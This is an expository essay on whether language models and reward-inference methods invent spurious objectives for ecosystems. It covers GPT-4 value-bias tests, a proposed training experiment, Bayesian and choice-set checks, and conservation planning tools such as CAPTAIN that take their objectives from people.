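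### What language models do with an imaginary hobby

A language model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, including the results of many such chains of retelling. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) used the psychologists' methods to test OpenAI's GPT-4. They made up a hobby called glubbing and gave the model a list of 100 people's weekly glubbing hours, drawn from a distribution with an average of 45. In one version of the prompt, people with more hours had better grades and doctors recommended the hobby. In another, fewer hours were better. The researchers then asked the model for the first number of hours that "comes to your mind", and ran each version 100 times.

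The model's answers averaged 46.7 when more glubbing was better and 36.5 when less was better. When the researchers asked for the average instead, its answers were close to the true average, so it could tell the two questions apart. When the list had no grades, its answers showed no significant shift from the average. Random grades had no significant effect either.

The version without grades bears most directly on forests. A list of hours is descriptive data, and GPT-4 gave no sign of treating some of the hours as better than others. However, the researchers asked it for a number of hours, not how much people ought to glub, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have recommended 45 hours to someone who asked for advice.

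Sivaprasad and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real quantities, such as cups of coffee a day. In 24 of 36 cases, its spontaneous answer was on the ideal side of its own estimate of the average. This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because 25 of the 36 answers were between 2 and 4, whatever the scale of the quantity. Even for calories in a day, the average answer was 3.7. A program that always answered 3 would have been on the ideal side 26 times.

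Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) published a larger version of the work, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. The project's website, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports tests of 15 models on 500 concepts from ten areas of life. Answers leaned towards the ideal across the models, and leaned further in larger models and in those with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests and give answers people prefer. When GPT-4 played a doctor, the recovery times it recommended were shorter than its own average more often than chance would explain. The paper appeared in July 2025, so it does not cover later models.

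Two papers offer another explanation for some of this drift, which is that language models are bad at picking numbers at random. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, its answers did not follow the curve, even when it could see its earlier ones. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a similar failure to instruction tuning. If tuned models keep giving the same few numbers, some of those numbers will happen to lie on the ideal side of the average, so a stronger lean in tuned models would be poor evidence that they have stronger ideals.

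Bad sampling doesn't easily explain the glubbing result, though, because the model's answers moved in different directions when the grades were reversed. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 combined the numbers with an ideal from the prompt, much as Bear and Knobe's participants did with stagnars. For real topics such as coffee or exercise, the prompt didn't include an ideal, so it had to come from training. The project's website lists its exact origin as an open question.

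### Norms that are already in the text

Norms about real ecosystems probably come partly from the vocabulary. People who write about nature call a reef healthy, a pasture degraded and a marsh restored. A model trained on the old range surveys, with their "excellent" and "poor" grades, could learn to associate climax vegetation with excellence without inferring anything from how common that vegetation is.

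Suppose a language model read the history of Broadbalk and advised letting the whole plot become a wood. The advice would look like an inference from the record of wheat, weeds and trees, but it might only repeat what people have written about woods. Either way, any objective the model attributed to the plot would be spurious, since the plot has none. But if the model were repeating what people had written, the assumptions behind that objective would have come from them rather than from the model.

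An inherited norm may have a good reason behind it. For example, someone who calls a lake degraded may mean that children can no longer swim there. A model that learns only to pair "degraded" with cloudy water does not learn that reason, just as the later Glerk parents knew the berries were forbidden but not why. Instruction tuning can also add norms if the people who rate a model's answers prefer advice that sounds protective of nature.

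The experiments with people have the same confound to some degree. Invented animals prevent participants from relying on what they have heard about real ones, such as zebras, but participants have still heard all their lives that nature knows best.

### An experiment that could separate the two

Researchers could test whether language models invent norms by training small models from scratch on records like those of the imaginary landscape of grass, shrub and forest. They would give the three types of cover meaningless names, such as dak, mip and tov, so that no other text could make one sound attractive. In half of the training sets, tov would cover 77% of the plots and dak 6%, and in the other half these percentages would be reversed.

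The researchers would give some models only these records. They would give other models the same records with evaluative words added, so that one type of cover was always "healthy" and the others "degraded". They would apply "healthy" to the common type in some sets and to the rare type in others.

A model trained only on numbers couldn't answer a question about what ought to happen, so every model would also need to be trained on the same ordinary text, perhaps about cooking and household repairs, from which the researchers had removed everything about nature. This text would teach the models how people use words like "should" and "better". It might also teach them that things usually have purposes, but it would affect all of them equally.

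The researchers would then ask which type of cover would be best for a plot and which would be worst, and would accept "none is better" as an answer. They need both questions because a model trained on thousands of uses of "tov" may give it as the answer to almost any question about plots. If the model answers "tov" to both, it is repeating a common word, not expressing a preference.

| Training records | If models infer norms from frequency | If models only repeat norms in the text |
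| --- | --- | --- |
| No evaluative words | Prefer the common type | No preference |
| Common type called healthy | Prefer the common type | Prefer the common type |
| Rare type called healthy | Pulled both ways | Prefer the rare type |

The two explanations predict the same answer when the common type is also the praised one. This is true of much real writing about undisturbed forest, so ordinary models' advice about forests can't show which explanation is correct.

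A further comparison would test whether a model's preference for the common type depends on who, if anyone, produced the pattern. Some records could describe plots that a gardener had tended for years, and others plots that nobody had touched. If the preference were equally strong in both cases, the model would be making the same mistake as the robot that concludes that Alice wants the island's wood.

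Small models might not behave like large ones. Instruction tuning might also change the results, so the researchers would have to test the models before and after tuning. They could instead put the bare records in a prompt for an existing large model, as Sivaprasad and colleagues did with glubbing, and ask what ought to happen to the plots. This would need far fewer resources, but a large model might recognise the change from dak through mip to tov as ecological succession and then answer based on text about forests in its training data.

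## How can a learner avoid inventing an objective?

The most dependable safeguard is to use the records only to learn how a system changes, and to ask people what they want from it. An analyst who still wants to infer an objective can allow for the possibility that there is none, check that the system really had the options in the model, and test whether the answer holds under other assumptions. These checks can reveal a spurious objective, but they can't prove that an objective is genuine.

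### Giving "no objective" a real chance

A Bayesian program can't infer that a landscape has no objective unless that is one of the hypotheses it considers. The agent-or-device test of Orseau and colleagues includes this hypothesis, because devices have no goals, and gives it half of the prior probability.

For the invented landscape of grass, shrub and forest, the prior alone can determine whether an analyst infers an objective. A softmax chooser with the log-frequency rewards behaves exactly as the landscape does, so each possible record has the same probability under the mechanical model and the reward model. An analyst who begins with odds of 99 to 1 against an objective will therefore still have those odds after a thousand years of records.

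A penalty for complexity breaks the tie only if it counts the reward model's arbitrary values as fitted numbers. The Bayesian information criterion, a common shortcut, divides a model's score by the square root of the number of observations for each fitted number. With 1,000 recorded changes, that is a factor of about 32 per number. The general reward table has nine free numbers and the mechanical model has six, so the penalty favours the mechanical model by about 32,000 to one. But if the analyst sets the three arbitrary values of V to zero, the reward model also has six free numbers and the odds are even again. A full Bayesian calculation wouldn't penalise those three values, because all choices of them fit equally well and averaging over them changes nothing.

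Raising the penalty on rewards until the forest has no objective could also make the learner miss a commuter's objective, because the commuter's record has a purely mechanical description too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* concludes that a program needs "normative assumptions", which it can't deduce from observations, and that watching a person in more situations doesn't necessarily help. The paper adds that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

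The prior therefore has to rest on evidence from outside the record. A commuter can say where she is going and has a brain that compares routes, while a forest has no known equivalent. This is a good reason to start by assuming that the forest is very unlikely to have an objective and the commuter is likely to have one.

A program that maximises expected reward may convert the whole landscape to forest even if it considers an objective very unlikely. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to the landscape having no objective and 1% to the log-frequency rewards. Under those rewards, at a discount factor of 0.9, turning a grass patch into forest by way of shrub is worth 2.49 more than keeping it as grass. Under "no objective", every plan is worth zero. The expected advantage of forest is therefore 0.025, which is small but positive, so the program converts the whole landscape as before. To prevent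 this, its designers have to make it stop and ask when "no objective" is probable, or give it some other objective that outweighs the 1%.

### Checking the list of options

The analyst can assign the landscape a reward only by treating each change of land cover as a choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In its main example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs infers that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

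The softmax rule shows where the mistake enters. Suppose a shopper sees two packs and buys the flashier one. A shopper who likes flashy packaging would pick it 90% of the time, and one who wants value for money would pick it 10% of the time, so her purchase multiplies the odds that she is the first kind of shopper rather than the second by nine. If she saw only that pack, both kinds would buy it with probability 1, so the purchase is no evidence either way.

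Freedman and colleagues simulated errors in a robot's list of the options a person was choosing from, using small grid worlds with lava to avoid and a goal to reach. In a typical run, the wrong list did not affect how well the robot then performed. The worst errors occurred when the person's real list lacked the best option and each list contained options missing from the other. In another experiment, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed she had also considered a path that avoided the lava, so it drew a very wrong conclusion about what she valued.

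A robot can easily tell that its list of a person's options is wrong if the person does something that isn't on it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default. The same check would never find an error in a list made for a forest, because the analyst makes that list from the changes in the record.

Before attributing an objective to a system, an analyst can require evidence that the system could have acted differently in the same situation, and that something in the system selected among the possible actions because of the results they would produce.

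| System | Sign of alternatives | What selects among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff clearing half of Broadbalk | They have switched methods | People who compare the plot with open ground |
| Guppy in a tank | It can turn either way | A nervous system that responds to the other fish |
| Tumour cell | Different genes mutate in different cells | Nothing when the mutation happens; competition between cells comes later |
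| Grass patch | Some patches turn to shrub and others don't | Seeds, weather and grazing, none of which depends on what is good for the patch |

The grass patch doesn't meet the selection condition. Variation alone isn't enough to infer an objective, since a die can land six ways without choosing any of them. The alternative must also be available to whatever does the selecting. In the peanut example, the cheaper pack didn't meet this condition because the shopper never considered it, even though it was on the shelf.

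This audit takes more work than the other checks because it may involve experiments, and it depends on some knowledge of how the system works. A strict analyst could wrongly reject an animal whose nervous system nobody has studied, while a lenient one could accept a thermostat. A thermostat does select between heating and not heating, but few people would care about its preferences.

### Trying other passive dynamics

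The inferred objective also depends on how the analyst assumes the system would change without control. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that in the linearly solvable model, the policy is a scaled version of the passive transition probabilities. If the analyst gets those probabilities wrong, the error appears in the inferred objective as a preference.

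The obvious precaution is to repeat the inference under several assumptions and publish all the answers. For the invented landscape, the answers were a preference for forest, a preference for grass and no preference. A manager who saw only the first answer might plant trees, but one who saw all three would have no reason to.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* recommends similar caution even when the observed system is a person. It suggests examining learned rewards carefully, combining IRL with other sources of data, and using planners that allow for errors in the reward. Learning similar rewards under a few different assumptions is only mildly reassuring, because the paper shows that small errors in the assumed dynamics can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the learned reward.

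More accurate passive dynamics don't solve the problem. Suppose the ecologist who blamed deer for holding back the trees replaces her guessed passive dynamics with measurements from fenced patches, and the grass there behaves just as she predicted. The method would still infer that the landscape prefers grass, and more fenced plots would keep confirming the figures. But she has measured the effect of deer, and it is still wrong to call that a preference. A target that stays stable in a sensitivity report may therefore be spurious, even though the report can discredit targets that don't.

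### Taking the objective from people

All these difficulties come from trying to infer an objective from the records. In Bayesian decision theory, people instead state how much they mind each outcome, and data determine how probable each outcome is under each action. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (Gimenez, Keller and Milleret, 2026) applies this approach to wildlife management.

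The best-documented example in conservation is CAPTAIN, a program that chooses areas to protect, presented in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022). It simulates a region as a grid of cells, in which individuals of many species die, spread and replace one another while human disturbance grows and the climate changes. At each step the program surveys the region and spends part of a fixed budget on protecting some cells. The user defines a reward, and the program learns by making small random changes to its policy, running the simulation, and keeping more of the changes that earned a higher reward.

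Silvestro and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation 250 times with each of several rewards. When the objective was to lose as few species as possible, and the program could survey the region at every step, it saved 26% more species than protecting areas at random. When the objective was to protect species of high commercial value, such as timber trees, it reduced species losses by only 10.9%. When the objective was to protect as much land as possible, it bought the cheapest cells. It protected 27.6% more cells than random protection did, but 13.6% more species died out.

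The rules of the simulated ecosystem were the same, so the differences came from the stated objectives. Under those rules, the mix of species in a disturbed cell shifts until it reaches equilibrium again. The program uses this to predict which species will survive, but it gets no reward for returning a cell to any particular mix.

Silvestro and colleagues also tested CAPTAIN on maps of 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The aim was to protect at least 10% of every species' range without protecting more than 10% of the land. CAPTAIN managed this in 68% of its runs, and Marxan, the most widely used planning program, in at most 2%. This is strong evidence that CAPTAIN can pursue a target somebody gives it. It doesn't show that the trees would survive, because the test used a single map with no changes over time.

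Bagley, Khoshnan and Petritsch (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Evolutionary and Ecological Processes*, apply the same division to evolving cells. They start from a standard equation for the share cᵢ of each type of cell in a population:

dcᵢ/dt = cᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here fᵢ is the growth rate of type i, which can depend on the other types present, and f̄ is the average growth rate. Suppose 10% of a tumour's cells resist a drug. Without the drug, resistant cells grow at a rate of 0.8 a week and the others at 1.0, so the average is 0.98 and the resistant share shrinks by about 1.8 percentage points a week. If the drug cuts the other cells' growth rate to 0.2, the average falls to 0.26 and the resistant share grows by about 5.4 points a week.

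A doctor would use this forecast to keep resistant cells rare, and a laboratory studying resistance could use it to breed more of them. Neither has to work out what the tumour is trying to do, unlike the researchers who treated tumours as expert decision-makers. Bagley and colleagues assume that the controller may not know the growth rates and has to learn them by intervening. They prove a limit on how much worse this controller does while learning than one that knew everything. The result is theoretical, and the proof covers a restricted class of equations.

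More recent work has mostly added objectives. In 2025 the CAPTAIN team extended the program to restoration, with separate rewards for storing carbon and protecting species. *Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity*, which includes an application to South America's Atlantic Forest, found that even a low or moderate weight on biodiversity greatly helped threatened species with a relatively small loss of carbon. *Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions and its Control* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to control a disease of deer. *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) considers both the average and the spread of possible outcomes in conservation planning. People must also decide how much risk to accept, because that can't be inferred from records.

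*BoreaRL* (2025), a simulated northern forest, lets users compare a learner with managers who aim for a fixed kind of forest. The stated objectives are to store carbon and limit the thawing of frozen ground. The best learner scored 8.5 on a combination of the two, while aiming for an all-conifer forest scored 4.1 and leaving tree density unchanged scored −2.5. The scores vary a lot between runs, but they suggest that holding a forest to one composition can be a poor way to get what people want from it.

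### Whose objective?

People rarely want the same thing. *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing local groups alternative plans, learning a reward from their answers, and adding it to CAPTAIN's biological reward. This method also learns from behaviour, but from the behaviour of people, who do have preferences.

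They warn that the most vocal or best-connected people may dominate the feedback, and that averaging can produce a plan that satisfies nobody. They propose instead choosing the plan under which the worst-served group does best. Suppose one plan scores 9 with fishers and 1 with hunters, and another scores 4 with both. The first plan has the higher average, 5 to 4, but they would choose the second because its lowest score is 4 rather than 1.

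The rule protects small groups, but it assumes that a 4 from the fishers means the same as a 4 from the hunters. A group that scored every plan close to zero would decide the outcome alone. Silvestro and colleagues accept that perhaps no plan will satisfy everyone and would offer several for discussion. They have no field results yet. They would use language models posing as local people only to test the software.

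### Lean's case for biodiversity

Lean, who argued that large ecosystems can't malfunction, also proposes an objective that he thinks most people have reason to share. He would protect species that support biodiversity and control those that reduce it, using causal-role functions to tell which are which. His reason is "option value", the value of keeping possibilities open. A species with unusual abilities may turn out to be useful, and nobody can use it after it has died out, so prudent people have a reason to preserve it whether or not they like it now.

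Lean's main example is the southern cassowary, a flightless bird about 1.8 metres tall that lives in the rainforests of Queensland, Australia. It spreads the seeds of 78 plant species, many with fruit too large for other local animals. Feral pigs destroy its nests, eat its eggs and chicks, and compete with it for fallen fruit. He concludes that people should control the pigs. His argument doesn't assume that the rainforest has a goal of keeping cassowaries, or that the pigs are making it malfunction.

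Option value gives less guidance on how much to spend. If each of the 78 plants had a one in 10,000 chance of one day being worth $100 million, keeping them all would be worth $780,000 on average, but both figures are guesses. A cautious person might pay more, and someone with urgent needs might pay nothing. Lean acknowledges that people must weigh such options against immediate wants, that they could choose other values, such as economic benefits, and that much of the dispute will remain political. His proposal still improves on an appeal to natural function, because an opponent can see the premise and dispute it.

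### When people choose badly

A learner that takes its objective from people gives no advice until they supply one. This is a drawback because objectives are hard to write down, which is partly why engineers developed IRL. People may also write down the wrong objective, as with the planner that maximised protected land. But a learner without an objective can still forecast the effects of fire, grazing or clearing, and someone who sees that protecting more land would mean losing species can change the objective.

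People may also reintroduce the idea of a balance of nature themselves. Sustainability in the Digital Age, a research network, describes a study that used AI to set conservation priorities for Canada. One of the study's four aims is "ecological integrity". Canada's national parks law defines that term partly as a condition that is characteristic of the natural region and likely to persist. The Salata Institute's *To restore a forest, know when to step back* describes a plan in which people set the goals and AI interprets the data, but also calls succession a form of "natural intelligence". Someone who takes that phrase literally might conclude that the forest knows best where it should end up.

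Asking people for their aims won't filter out such beliefs, and a program that learns from their feedback would copy them. It helps to ask why people prefer a particular state. If a manager wants conifers because they shelter a rare bird, her reason still holds after she learns that the forest isn't trying to grow conifers. It may not hold if she wants them only because she thinks they belong there. People do revise their aims. Lynch (2025) describes conservation as a succession of goals, each added to the earlier ones rather than replacing them.

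Facts about dynamics can also rule out aims. Suppose a manager wants grass to cover half of the invented landscape, where it settles at 6% on its own. Each year 40% of the grass turns to shrub or forest, and very little turns back. To hold grass at half, a crew would have to clear 18 to 19% of all the patches every year. A crew that could clear only 10% would end up with about 30% grass. The manager may decide that half is too expensive, but the figures don't imply that 30% is better than half, or that 6% is best. Someone who values open ground enough to pay for the clearing isn't making a mistake about the landscape.
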